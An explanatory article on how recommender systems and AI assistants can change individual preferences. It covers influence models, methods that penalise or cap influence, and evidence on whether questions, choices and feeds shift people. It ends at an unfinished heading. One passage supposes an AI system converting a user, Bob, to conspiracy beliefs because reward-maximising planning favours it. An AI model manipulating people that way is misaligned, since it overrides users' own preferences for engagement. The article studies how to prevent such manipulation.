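# Learning how one person's preferences change without changing them

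## What is a model of preference change, and why would a system need one for each person?

A model of preference change is a rule that predicts how a person's preferences will change over time, partly on their own and partly in response to what the person sees, reads or hears. Such models have a new use in AI assistants and in recommender systems, which pick the items in a news feed or on a video site. These systems choose much of what a person sees, so they can change what the person wants. A designer who wants to avoid manipulating people has to know how large that change is.

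Take a news feed whose operator wants to serve one reader without steering her. She has lately clicked on more crime stories than usual, and the feed could show her more of them. If her tastes barely react to what she sees, the extra stories satisfy a passing interest, but if her tastes react strongly, the stories create an interest she would not otherwise have had. The operator does not know which kind of reader she is, and asking her may not help. Paul, Cruz Juarez and colleagues (2026), in *On Online Control of Opinion Dynamics*, note that people rarely judge their own susceptibility accurately, so surveys are a poor way to measure it.

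### The parts of a model

A person's *preference state* is what they would favour at a given moment. The symbol x stands for a state described by one number, and p for a state described by a list of numbers, such as one per topic. The *preference dynamics* are the rule for how this state changes over time, both by itself and in response to what the person is shown. A *policy* is the rule a system uses to decide what to show or say next, such as "pick the topic with the most clicks so far" or "pick at random". *Natural drift* is the change in preferences that would occur without the system's influence, as when an interest in crime news fades after a famous trial ends. A *probe* is an item, question or message that a system chooses partly to learn how the person responds.

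A system can't observe a preference state directly, so it needs a *choice model*, an assumed rule that links that state to the choices the system can record. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2018) uses a simple one. A reader's opinion on an issue lies between −1 and +1, each article argues for one side, and the chance of a click rises linearly with how well the article matches the reader's opinion. A reader at 0.4 clicks on 70% of the articles on her own side and 30% of those on the other. A system could calculate the 0.4 from her clicks, provided that her opinion didn't change while the system was counting them.

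In that model the reader's preference keeps changing, because every headline moves it a little whether she clicks or not. Many recommender systems ignore this. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2024) gives the example of matrix factorisation, a standard method that fills the gaps in a table of users' ratings and treats each rating as fixed. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) describes the same omission in language models, where current methods of reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it) count people's immediate preferences but do not penalise the decline of those preferences over long periods.

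### A toy example with two readers

The following equation is a toy example with invented numbers. It assumes that one number can represent a reader's taste for crime news, that the taste responds in proportion to exposure, and that the reader's baseline is fixed and known.

x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t) + w(t)

Here x(t) is the number of crime stories the reader would pick on day t from a full selection, minus her long-run usual number. The exposure u(t) is how many crime stories the feed shows her beyond those she would have seen anyway. The persistence a is the share of today's x that remains tomorrow. The *influence coefficient* b is how much one unit of exposure changes this person's preference state. The random change w(t) represents the effect of everything else that happens to her, and has mean zero and standard deviation σ (sigma).

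Let a be 0.9, and let two readers, Ruth and Martin, both start at x = 1. Ruth's b is 0.1 and Martin's is 0.5. The feed shows each of them one extra crime story a day. Without the random term, Ruth's x after one step is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.0. Martin's is 0.9 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.4 after one step and 0.9 × 1.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.76 after two.

| Day | Either reader, no extra stories | Ruth (b = 0.1), one extra story a day | Martin (b = 0.5), one extra story a day |
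|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 1.000 | 1.400 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 1.000 | 1.760 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 1.000 | 2.084 |

Without the feed, Ruth's interest would have faded to 0.729. The feed kept it 0.271 higher, an effect that comparing her interest before and after would miss. The feed raised Martin's interest by 2.084 − 0.729 = 1.355, five times as much. In general, n days of constant exposure u shift a person's interest by b × u × (1 − aⁿ)/(1 − a), wherever it started.

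Whether such a shift matters depends partly on how much the person's preferences fluctuate anyway. If σ is 0.2, random changes over three days have a standard deviation of about 0.31 for either reader. Ruth's shift is too small to distinguish from that random variation, while Martin's is more than four times the standard deviation. The exposure is therefore harmless for Ruth, at least over three days and on this topic, but has a strong effect on Martin. If it continued indefinitely, Ruth would settle at one extra story a day and Martin at five.

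Published models have much the same form as the toy equation. In Rossi and colleagues' model, a reader's new opinion is a weighted average of her original prejudice, her current opinion and the latest article's position, so the weight on the article corresponds to b. Exposure can also lower a preference, which would make b negative. *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues, 2020) models a listener who tires of a song with repetition and recovers when it is absent.

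A single b can be too simple. In the model in *On personal recommendations in social networks* (Grünter, Johansson and Fontan, 2026), a recommendation loses force as it gets further from what the person already thinks. In one example, opinions run from −1 to 1 and everyone receives the same constant recommendation. Once it exceeds about 0.78, a second stable resting point appears further from the target, and the group can get stuck there, so pushing harder can backfire. For people like these, b at best summarizes how they respond to small changes near their present view. The model also gives every person the same sensitivity. Grünter and colleagues present this as a simplification for preliminary work, but Ruth and Martin show that it is risky.

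### Why penalising influence requires a model

Like the table, proposals to stop systems from manipulating people use the difference between where a person ends up and where they would otherwise have been. Where they would otherwise have been is never observed, so it has to come from a model.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) scores each recommended item by three sets of preferences: those the person has under the recommender, those they had at the start, and those they would have developed if a recommender had picked items at random. The recommender does best by choosing items that score well on all three. Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, for whom they knew how preferences changed. A recommender trained only for long-term engagement scored 7.49 by current preferences, −0.08 by initial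 preferences and −1.09 by the preferences users would have developed under random recommendations. When trained on all three scores, it scored 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57. The simulated users were somewhat less engaged but stayed much closer to the tastes they would otherwise have had. For real users, someone must first estimate how preferences change, and the paper proposes doing this from records of past interactions.

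*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) arrives at the same requirement by a different method. It evaluates each action as if the person's preferences had taken the values they would have had under some default action. A system then gains nothing by changing the preferences, although it may still change them as a side effect. According to the paper, the effects this method needs are not *identifiable* from experiments beyond a single time step, which means that even unlimited experimental data would not narrow each one to a single value. Doing so requires further assumptions about cause and effect.

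*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes a limit instead of a penalty. The method measures the distance between a person's expected preference state under the system and under a baseline policy, then caps both the distance at each moment and its total over time. Suppose the toy feed had a total budget of 1 over three days. Ruth's daily distances are 0.1, 0.19 and 0.271, which add up to 0.561 and stay within the budget. Martin's add up to 2.805. Suppose also that nine readers in ten are like Ruth, one is like Martin, and the operator knows only the average influence coefficient, b = 0.14. The predicted total is 0.785, so the operator approves the policy, and Martin receives nearly three times the permitted influence. Martin is a *susceptible person*, someone whose influence coefficient is far above the population average, and a model of the average reader doesn't protect him.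 Whether real people differ as much as Ruth and Martin is an empirical question.

### The dynamic-reward formalism

The most general statement of the problem comes from Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a system that acts step by step. It consists of a set of states of the world, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of the next state, and one fixed reward function that rates what happens. Their dynamic-reward version adds a set of possible cognitive states of the person, which they write θ. A cognitive state covers anything that affects how the person rates events, including beliefs and moods, and each θ has its own reward function. The transition rule becomes

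T(s(t+1), θ(t+1) | s(t), θ(t), action(t)),

the probability of the next world state and the next cognitive state together, given the present ones and the system's action. Because the next θ depends on the present θ, preferences can change by themselves. Because it also depends on the action, the system can influence them. The toy equation is a small case in which θ is x and the action is u.

The formalism also defines "influence" exactly. An inaction policy, which always does nothing, produces some probability distribution over the paths that θ might take. Any policy that produces a different distribution influences the person. By this definition the toy feed influences both Ruth and Martin, since any nonzero b and u change the distribution. To tell how much it influences each of them, we also need the value of b.

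A system needs a model of preference change to measure its influence on a person, but the model does not settle which influence is acceptable. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into someone who rates further exposures at +100. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, and plans more than two steps ahead, will always choose to convert him. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives, and each either permitted undesirable influence or was so cautious that it often favoured doing nothing. They assumed that the system knew how preferences change, but they point out that in practice it would have to learn this.

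### Systems in use have no neutral action

In the toy example, u = 0 means "no influence", and the formalism represents this with the inaction policy. Nothing in a working system clearly corresponds to it. A feed that shows no crime stories still fills the space with something else, and an empty feed sends the reader to another source. An assistant that declines to compare two job offers leaves its user to be influenced by how the employers present them. Kanwal and Tran conclude that systems which structure interaction are never neutral, and they let the baseline vary with the setting. For an educational program, it might be what a human tutor would have done.

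Showing random content is no closer to having no influence. Carroll and colleagues (2022) use a random recommender to approximate having no system, and call the resulting changes natural preference shifts. Yet their simulated users also drifted under it, towards the opposite end of the range from where the engagement-seeking recommenders took them. The toy model shows why this can happen. Suppose a tenth of all stories are about crime and the feed shows 30 stories a day at random. A reader who would otherwise see one crime story a day now sees three, so her exposure is u = 2. In the long run, this moves Ruth to 2 and Martin to 10. An operator who cannot avoid influencing users has to compare the possible influences, which requires an estimate of b.

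### Why learning the influence coefficient disturbs the person

If u is always zero, b drops out of the equation and can't be estimated from any amount of data. Constant exposure isn't much better for a real person, because her baseline is also unknown and has to be added to the equation as a constant c. If she sees exactly one extra story every day, we can learn only the sum c + b. If that sum is 0.5, she may be as susceptible as Martin, or she may be immune to the feed and just fond of crime stories. We can tell these apart only by varying u, which changes x whenever b is not zero.

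In the method of Paul and colleagues, the planner updates its estimate of a person's susceptibility only when it intervenes. The correction is the latest prediction error multiplied by a term proportional to the size of the intervention, so it is zero when there is no intervention. Liu and colleagues estimate how a listener's preferences change by playing each item many times in a row, which tires the listener of it. Their estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of plays, so halving it takes four times as many plays. They also note that an algorithm cannot reset a person to the starting state and try again.

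In the toy example, suppose the operator could see x directly and knew a. Showing one extra story for one day would give a reading of b plus the random change. With σ at 0.2, a reading of 0.3 would fit Ruth and Martin equally well. Five extra stories would separate them clearly, since the expected responses are 0.5 and 2.5. But those responses are changes in what the two readers want, and nearly half of each change would remain a week later. The size of the change is proportional to b, so the probe most affects the person whom the operator most needs to identify.

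### Three aims that are easy to confuse

Personalisation usually aims to learn what a person prefers now, which takes a choice model and some recorded choices. Ruth and Martin both begin at x = 1 and would make the same choices on the first day, so perfect knowledge of their present tastes would not show which of them the feed could steer.

In the toy equation, knowing the rule of change means knowing a, b and σ. These are enough to calculate the feed's expected influence without knowing x, because the equation is linear and the starting point cancels out. But in the model of Grünter and colleagues, the effect of a recommendation depends on its distance from the person's current opinion, so a system would need to know both the state and the rule.

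Leaving a person unchanged can mean keeping their preference state still or letting them follow the path they would have taken anyway, and these two aims conflict. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, treat the first, stationary preferences, as a goal and link it to non-manipulation. A daily crime story that holds Ruth's preference state at 1.0 meets the first aim but violates the second. Holding someone still can also require constant pressure of exactly the right size, which differs between people. Ruth needs one extra story a day, while Martin needs one every five days on average. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the objection to societies, arguing that assistants that tie people to their past preferences could slow the development of shared values.

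The second aim can serve the third, because an operator who knows Martin's b can avoid steering him. It can also serve the opposite purpose. Paul and colleagues estimate susceptibility so that they can move people to a chosen opinion with less effort, and they don't need to avoid the disturbance that estimation causes, because it pushes people towards that opinion. But when an operator wants to leave Martin alone, each probe that reveals his b also steers him slightly, which is what the probe was meant to help prevent.

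## Does asking a person a question, or watching them choose, change what they prefer?

Asking a reader how much crime news she wants, or offering her two stories and recording which one she opens, is less intrusive than showing her extra crime stories. Either method could still affect her, since people sometimes behave differently after answering a question about their plans and often rate things differently after choosing between them. A change caused by measuring or probing a person is called an *observer effect*. Its size determines whether a system can ignore the effects of its questions and the choices it offers, or must count them as part of its own influence.

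### Questions and later behaviour

The best-known evidence that questions change behavior comes from car purchases. Morwitz, Johnson and Schmittlein (1993), in *Does Measuring Intent Change Behavior?*, found that asking people once whether they intended to buy a product made them more likely to buy it. Levav and Fitzsimons (2006), in *When Questions Change Behavior*, give the figures: in a nationally representative sample of more than 40,000 people, a question about buying a car raised purchases over the next six months by more than 35%. That is a relative increase, and few people buy a car in that time. If 3 people in 100 would have bought one anyway (an invented figure), the question would have produced about one extra buyer per 100.

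Asking people about a behaviour can change whether they do it. Psychologists call this the question-behaviour effect, and careful tests have found a smaller effect than early ones did. In the first demonstration (Sherman, 1980), 31% of people who had predicted whether they would perform a socially desirable act later reported performing it, compared with 4% of those who had made no prediction. In *The question-behaviour effect*, Wilding, Conner and colleagues (2016) combined 94 tests on topics including vaccination, shopping and voting, and found an average standardised difference of 0.14, with smaller effects in the better-controlled studies.

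The largest set of randomised trials gives an even smaller estimate of how much asking people questions changes their behaviour. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) pooled 43 trials with about 104,000 people and found a standardised difference of 0.06 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.09) between those who had answered questions and those who had not. A standardised difference is the gap between the averages of two groups, divided by the standard deviation among individuals. For example, if people's inclinations to attend a health check follow a bell curve, and everyone above a certain threshold attends, then a shift of 0.06 would raise attendance from 50% among people who weren't asked to about 52.4% among those who were, or one extra person for every 40 or so questionnaires.

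Even that may be too high. In six trials, the researchers preregistered their protocol, publishing their plan before collecting data so that they could not pick a flattering analysis afterwards. The average effect in those six trials was −0.02, with an interval of −0.07 to 0.04, compared with 0.09 in the other 37. Miles and colleagues also found signs that trials without an effect tended to go unpublished. However, the average effect was 0.07 in the 22 trials with the lowest risk of bias, and a single trial of bowel-cancer screening supplied two thirds of the people in the preregistered group. The average effect of a health questionnaire is therefore probably between zero and three extra people per hundred.

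### What a small average can hide

A few people could react strongly even when the average is this small. Suppose that nine people in ten do not react to a question and the tenth shifts by 0.6. The average is 0.06, as in the trials, but attendance among the people who react rises from 50% to 73%. Trials that compare one group with another would give the same result if everybody moved slightly, so they offer little reassurance about a susceptible person such as Martin in the earlier example.

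Opposite reactions can also cancel out in an average. Morwitz and colleagues found that asking repeatedly made people with little intention of buying even less likely to buy. If a survey made keen people more likely to buy and reluctant people less likely to buy by equal amounts, its average effect would be zero even though it had changed almost everyone.

The wording of a question can also affect what people choose. In one of Levav and Fitzsimons' experiments, 99 undergraduates answered a short consumer survey, spent an hour on unrelated tasks and then chose between cookies and rice cakes. Of the students whose survey had not mentioned fatty food, 92% chose the cookies, compared with 65% of those who had estimated how likely they were to eat fatty food in the coming week and 38% of those who had estimated how likely they were to *avoid* it. These percentages are rough because each group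 had only about 25 members. But the two questions about fatty food gather nearly the same information, so a system that picked the clearer one would also affect how strongly people were pushed away from the cookies.

All these studies measured what people did, not what they preferred. According to one explanation that Wilding and colleagues review, a question brings an existing attitude to mind, and the person then acts on it more consistently. Someone who attends a health check after filling in a questionnaire may value his health as much as before and simply have remembered the appointment. In that case, his preference state x is unchanged, but the link between x and his behaviour has changed. Some experiments support this explanation by showing that people with favourable attitudes tend to do more after a question, and people with unfavourable attitudes sometimes do less. But in other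 experiments, making a prediction did not bring attitudes to mind any faster.

An operator who recorded only behaviour could therefore mistake the effect of a reminder for a change in preference. They could also miss a real change, since a question could alter what someone wants without affecting what they do in the next few months. The trials put a rough limit on how much questions change health behaviour on average, but not on how much they change preferences.

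### Brehm's experiment and the objection to it

Experiments on choice measure preferences more directly, because they ask people how much they like things before and after choosing. The psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the standard design in 1956. A participant ranks or rates a set of objects, chooses between two that she placed close together, and then ranks or rates the set again. Researchers add how far the chosen object rose to how far the rejected one fell, and call the total the spread. If she chooses her 7th-ranked print over her 9th, and later ranks them 6th and 11th, the spread is 1 + 2 = 3.

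For half a century, experiments of this type found a positive spread. The usual explanation was cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having rejected something attractive, which people relieve by deciding that they never liked it much. On that view, when a feed offers a reader two stories, opening one makes her like that type more and the other type less.

Chen and Risen (2010) showed in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that the design produces a spread even when nobody's preferences change. Their proof assumes only that ratings are right on average but contain some error, and that choices depend at least partly on preferences. A person who gives two objects the same rating therefore rarely likes them equally. She tends to choose the one she already liked more, and to rate it above the other the second time.

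A toy example with invented numbers shows the size of this artefact. Nora's true liking for films is normally distributed with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. Each time she rates a film, her rating is her true liking plus a random error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. Her true likings never change, and when she chooses between two films, she takes the one she truly likes more.

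Nora gives two films a 5. For each film, the best estimate of her true liking is also 5, with a variance of (1 × 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.5. The difference between the two true likings therefore has a variance of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Because this difference is normally distributed with mean zero, its average absolute size is √(2/π), or about 0.8. So the film she chooses has an average true liking of 5.4, and the one she rejects 4.6. The errors in her second ratings average out to zero, so those ratings differ by 0.8 on average, although her first ratings were equal. Brehm's method would count this 0.8 as a change in preference, even though her true likings stayed the same.

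The gap shrinks as Nora's choices become less reliable, because they reveal less about her preferences. Adding an error with a standard deviation of 1 to her comparison of the two films cuts the gap to about 0.56, and choosing by coin toss removes it. This suggests two ways to separate a real effect from the artefact. Researchers can collect the second rating *before* the choice, so that choosing cannot have affected it, or they can let chance decide while making people believe that they chose. The table shows the result each design would give if choosing had no effect on Nora, and if choosing itself widened the gap by 0.3.

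| Order of events | Gap if choosing changes nothing | Gap if choosing adds 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate, choose, rate again | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Rate, rate again, choose | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Rate, choose blindly, rate again | 0 | 0.3 |

Chen and Risen compared the first two designs using art prints. In their first study, 80 students ranked fifteen prints twice. Each student also chose between the prints they had ranked 7th and 9th, either before the second ranking or after it, with only a small chance of taking home any particular print. The spread was 2.20 places for those who chose before the second ranking and 1.75 for those who chose after it, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the second study, 100 students knew they would receive the print they chose. The spreads were 1.94 and 0.94 respectively, and the difference just missed the conventional threshold for significance (p =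 0.06). Students who had not yet chosen therefore showed about half of the apparent effect in the second study and most of it in the first.

The same error can arise when preference change is measured by choices instead of ratings. Chen and Risen discuss an experiment in which four-year-olds chose between two of three equally rated stickers, and then between the one they had rejected and the third. The children took the rejected sticker only 37% of the time. The experimenters had expected 50%, and concluded that rejecting the sticker had made it less attractive. But if A is the sticker a child chose first, B the one rejected and C the third, the child must rank them ABC, ACB or CAB. C ranks above B in two of these orders, so a child with fixed preferences should take B about a third of the time.

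The artefact would mislead an AI system as easily as it misled psychologists. Suppose an assistant records Nora's ratings of several films, helps her choose one, asks for her ratings again and attributes the change to its own influence. It would conclude that she is easy to sway, when it has only learned more about what she already liked.

### What remains after the correction

Chen and Risen's proof shows that the older experiments could not establish whether choosing changes preferences, though it may still do so. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated people with fixed preferences and found that hard choices between similar items produced a clear spread, while easy choices produced almost none. Psychologists had counted this pattern as support for cognitive dissonance, because hard choices should cause more discomfort. Much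 of the supporting detail in the older literature is therefore uninformative too.

Izuma and Murayama then pooled the four studies that had adequately corrected the problem and found a standardised effect of 0.26, compared with 0.61 in an earlier meta-analysis that had not made the correction. One of the four studies used a blind choice, in which participants believed they were picking between two holiday destinations flashed on a screen for two milliseconds, but the screen had shown only meaningless strings of letters. They later gave higher ratings to the places they thought they had picked.

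Four studies are limited evidence, but later evidence is stronger. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 corrected studies with 2,191 people and found an effect of 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), with no sign of publication bias. If two groups have bell-shaped scores with equal variation, an effect of this size puts the average chooser above about 66% of the comparison group. The effect is several times larger than that of questions on health behaviour, but the two are not directly comparable because one is based on ratings collected within an experiment and the other on actions often taken months later.

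Choosing seems to change how much people say they like things, but it is still unclear what kind of change this is. Lee and Pezzulo (2026), in *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework*, describe a person who rates a chocolate bar and an orange equally highly, mainly for their taste. When she has to choose between them, taste doesn't decide it, so she thinks about health and takes the orange. She is still thinking about health when she rates the snacks again, and she now rates the orange higher. *Decision makers consider all options in choice triplets* (2025) calls this kind of change "value refinement".

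Lee and Pezzulo cite an analysis of earlier experiments in which the ratings people gave after choosing contained more information about the choice than the ratings they gave before it. If random rating errors alone produced the spread, the order should make no difference. The test rules out this simplest form of the artefact, but the result could also occur if people merely rated more carefully the second time. Whether a question reveals a preference or creates one matters in practice for a system that aims not to manipulate. A question that helps someone notice that she cares about health has arguably served her, while one that makes her like the orange because she happened to pick it has not, yet the second rating looks the same in both cases.

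### A null result with money at stake

In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) ran the largest single test of whether the act of choosing itself changes preferences, and found no effect. They objected that most experiments used hypothetical choices between poorly described options, such as holiday destinations known only by name. They instead used lotteries with stated prizes and probabilities, and paid participants according to one of their choices.

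Their design controls what people choose without deceiving them. In one example, the target lottery paid £3.60 with a probability of 56% and £1.20 otherwise. Half of the participants saw the target next to an obviously worse alternative, with the same prizes but only a 51% chance of the larger one. The other half saw it next to an obviously better alternative, with a 61% chance. Almost anyone who prefers more money to less will choose the target in the first case and reject it in the second, so chance rather than personal taste determines who chooses it. Everyone then chose between the target and a new lottery that was neither clearly better nor clearly worse, which in this example paid £3.20 with a probability of 62% and £1.40 otherwise.

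If choosing something made people like it more, those who had chosen the targets should have picked them more often in the second round than those who had rejected them. On average, those who had chosen them picked 6.05 of the eight targets, and those who had rejected them picked 6.02. In both groups, 47% picked the lottery just described. Alós-Ferrer and Granic had preregistered the test and recruited 840 people, of whom 586 entered the main comparison. They had planned for 650 in order to detect an effect of 0.2, but 586 was more than enough to detect one of 0.40.

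Half of the eight comparisons were so easy that more than 85% of people chose the target whether they had chosen or rejected it before, which left little room for an effect. In the four harder ones, people chose the target about 60% of the time if they had chosen it earlier and 58% if they had rejected it. There could still be a small effect, but not one near the size that Enisman and colleagues report.

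The two findings can both be right. The lottery experiment differed from the others in at least two ways: the options were fully described, and the first choice required no trade-off. Someone who takes a 56% chance of £3.60 over a 51% chance of the same prize gives up nothing and has nothing to think over. Dissonance theory and the idea that people refine their values while deliberating both predict little change in such a case. The experiment shows that an obvious choice between well-defined options does not change preferences, but its design cannot separate the effect of the clear description from the effect of the obviousness.

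### Estimating revaluation for one person

The studies so far report group averages, but a system needs an estimate of how much choosing changes this particular person's preferences. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* (Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to estimate this for each individual without a second round of ratings.

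One reanalysis used data from an experiment in which 30 people first stated how much they would pay for each of 60 snacks, from nothing to $3. Each person then made 210 choices between pairs of snacks during about 21 minutes of brain scanning, knowing they would get to eat one of the snacks they chose. Every snack appeared seven times, and 60 of the pairs appeared twice.

The stated prices predicted choices poorly. People chose the snack they had priced higher only 64% of the time. For 26 of the 30 people, their other choices predicted a given choice better than their prices did. When a pair came up a second time, people were more likely to repeat their decision if they had made few other choices in between. Fixed preferences with random errors would not produce that pattern, because such errors do not depend on how much time has passed.

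To measure the change, Zylberberg and colleagues wrote an algorithm called Reval. It starts with the prices the person stated and goes through their choices in order. After each choice, it adds an amount δ (delta) to the value of the chosen snack and subtracts δ from the value of the rejected one, then uses the new values whenever either snack appears again. A logistic regression (a standard formula that turns differences in value into probabilities of choice) measures how well these running values predict what the person chose. Reval repeats this for many sizes of δ and keeps the one that predicts best. If the best δ is zero, updating the values does not improve the predictions.

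The best δ was above zero for all 30 people and averaged $0.18. If someone prices two snacks at $1.50 each and picks the first, an average δ would put the first at $1.68 and the second at $1.32, a gap of $0.36 on a $3 scale. Zylberberg and colleagues also estimated δ by a simpler method, which counts how often a person has previously chosen and rejected each snack, and got almost identical results. In a version of Reval with separate amounts for the two snacks, the chosen one gained more than the rejected one lost.

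The estimates also varied from person to person. The standard error of the average was $0.016, which for 30 people implies a standard deviation of about $0.09. If the estimates follow a bell curve, about a third fall outside the range from $0.09 to $0.27. Part of this variation must be estimation error, so the true differences between people are smaller.

### Checks against other explanations

Adding an adjustable number such as δ to an algorithm can always improve its fit a little, so Zylberberg and colleagues ran Reval on simulated people whose values never moved from their stated prices. The best-fitting δ was close to zero and the predictions hardly improved. Reval's values also predicted decision times, which were not used in the fitting. People took longer to decide when the updated values of the two snacks were close together. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain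 region associated with value, correlated with the updated values after controlling for the stated prices.

None of this answers Chen and Risen's objection, which concerns people who misstate their values, because the simulated people had stated theirs correctly. If someone's true values are fixed but the prices she stated are wrong, each choice reveals part of the error, and Reval will record the correction as a change in value. Zylberberg and colleagues tested for this by running the algorithm backwards, from the last choice to the first. If values are fixed, choices reveal as much about them in either order. Reval predicted choices better in the true order, so the values had changed during the session.

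The backward run still did better than the stated prices. Zylberberg and colleagues built a model of deliberation that reproduces this result, but they acknowledge that they cannot rule out other causes, such as errors in the prices. Some of the $0.18 may therefore be a correction of those errors, and the real change per choice may be smaller. In a second data set, the true order again predicted better than the reverse. In a third, 31 people alternated between choosing the snack they liked more and the one they liked less, and there was no significant difference between the two orders. Zylberberg and colleagues suspect that the alternation interfered.

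δ also doesn't show that choosing *causes* the change. In Zylberberg and colleagues' model of deliberation, making a decision has no special effect. A person considers each snack by drawing one impression after another, each slightly similar to the last, until one snack is far enough ahead. The next time a snack appears, its impressions continue from where they stopped. When Zylberberg and colleagues ran Reval on choices simulated with this model, it again found a positive δ for everyone.

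In that model, thinking about a snack changes its value, so a system that prompted the thinking would be responsible for the change. But the paper also mentions slower shifts in a person's state of mind, such as growing hunger or a craving for sugar. Those would be natural drift, which the choices reveal but don't cause. Reval gives one number for both, so that number is not the influence coefficient of being asked to choose.

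Separating the effect of choosing from natural drift requires a comparison with things the person was never asked to choose between. *Decisions bias future choices by modifying hippocampal associative memories* (2020) reports such a comparison. In its first experiment, 40 people learned to associate images with rewards and then made choices that included some of the images. Later, they preferred high-value images they had already chosen to equally valuable ones that had not appeared in those choices. Natural drift cannot easily explain the difference, because it would affect both kinds of image alike. Familiarity might explain it, because people tend to like what they have seen more often. This matters less to a system that is trying to avoid changing preferences, because the extra exposure also results from offering the choice.

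### When measurement disturbs and when it hardly does

Asking people questions or having them choose seems to change their preferences most when they have to work out what they want. According to Lee and Pezzulo, the spread is largest when two options are close in value or when people are unsure how much they value them. Morwitz and colleagues found weaker effects among people who already had experience with the product. The lottery experiment fits the same pattern, since its probabilities were stated and its answers were obvious, which left people little to work out.

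Familiarity alone does not keep preferences stable, though. Most people know what they think of a chocolate bar, but Zylberberg and colleagues still found that the values people placed on snacks shifted within half an hour. Choosing a snack means weighing taste, calories and healthiness with no fixed rule for how much each should count, while a lottery over two sums of money leaves far less to decide. Zylberberg and colleagues do not know whether their result extends beyond food, whose appeal changes with hunger.

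Similar questions from an AI assistant can therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to change what a person prefers. Suppose a user wants a flight, and the assistant asks whether she would take the 9 a.m. departure for £80 or the noon departure for £140. She can probably answer from what she already wants, and answering is unlikely to change it. Now suppose she is wondering what to do after university, and the assistant asks whether she cares more about security or adventure. She may never have compared the two until the question framed her choice that way, and her answer may become a reason for later choices. The assistant also has more reason to ask this second kind of question, because it knows least about her preferences where she has not made up her mind.

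Recording a choice that a person would have made anyway does not add to any change in her preferences. When a reader picks a story from a page she would have opened anyway, she may then value the stories differently, but she would have done so without the recording. The disturbance to her preferences comes from deciding which stories to show together.

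## How far do recommendations and AI conversations shift people, and does the shift wear off?

To find out whether a reader is more like Ruth or Martin, an operator could change what she sees, or have an AI assistant argue with her, and record how much she changes. Recent randomised experiments have done both with thousands of people. Most measured attitudes, meaning what people say they think of a policy, a party or an act, and some measured only behaviour. A few researchers checked weeks or months later how much of the change remained.

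### A week of reordered posts

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed what people saw on X (formerly Twitter) without the company's help. During the 2024 US election campaign, 1,256 users installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. The extension left the feeds unchanged for three days. For the next seven, it reordered them so that some people saw fewer posts expressing hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and others saw more. Each group had a control group with an unaltered feed.

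The day after the experiment ended, participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1), and people who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). Anger and sadness changed by about four or five points out of 100 while people were scrolling, but there was no significant effect on emotions in the later survey.

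The reordering had no measurable effect on how often people opened X or how often they reposted or liked posts, so an operator who looked only at engagement would have missed the two-degree shift. The last survey came a day after the treatment, so we can't estimate from this experiment how long the shift lasted.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching X's algorithm on for some users and off for others. In 2023, users could choose between a chronological feed, which showed the newest posts from accounts they followed, and an algorithmic feed, which added posts from other accounts and reordered them all. The researchers randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about a quarter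 had been using the chronological feed before the experiment, and the rest had been using the algorithmic one.

Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved people's views on policy and current news in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations (0.04 to 0.21). For example, 25.2% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Party loyalty and hostility to the other side did not change, and the estimated effect on the two combined was almost exactly zero.

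Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of these attitudes. The estimate on the same overall index was 0.017 standard deviations, still in the conservative direction. Its p-value of 0.45 implies a confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, which excludes a complete reversal (about −0.12). Gauthier and colleagues note that an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram also replaced algorithmic feeds with chronological ones and found no effect on political attitudes.

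This doesn't prove that the algorithm's effect is permanent, because the two estimates come from different people, and nobody in the experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off again. The algorithmic feed was the default, so anyone on the chronological feed had chosen it, and these users were older, more educated and more interested in news. Reweighting the groups to match on such characteristics did not change the results. But people who like to control what they see may react differently to being switched to an algorithm, and Gauthier and colleagues say they cannot rule this out.

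### Why the effect can outlast the feed

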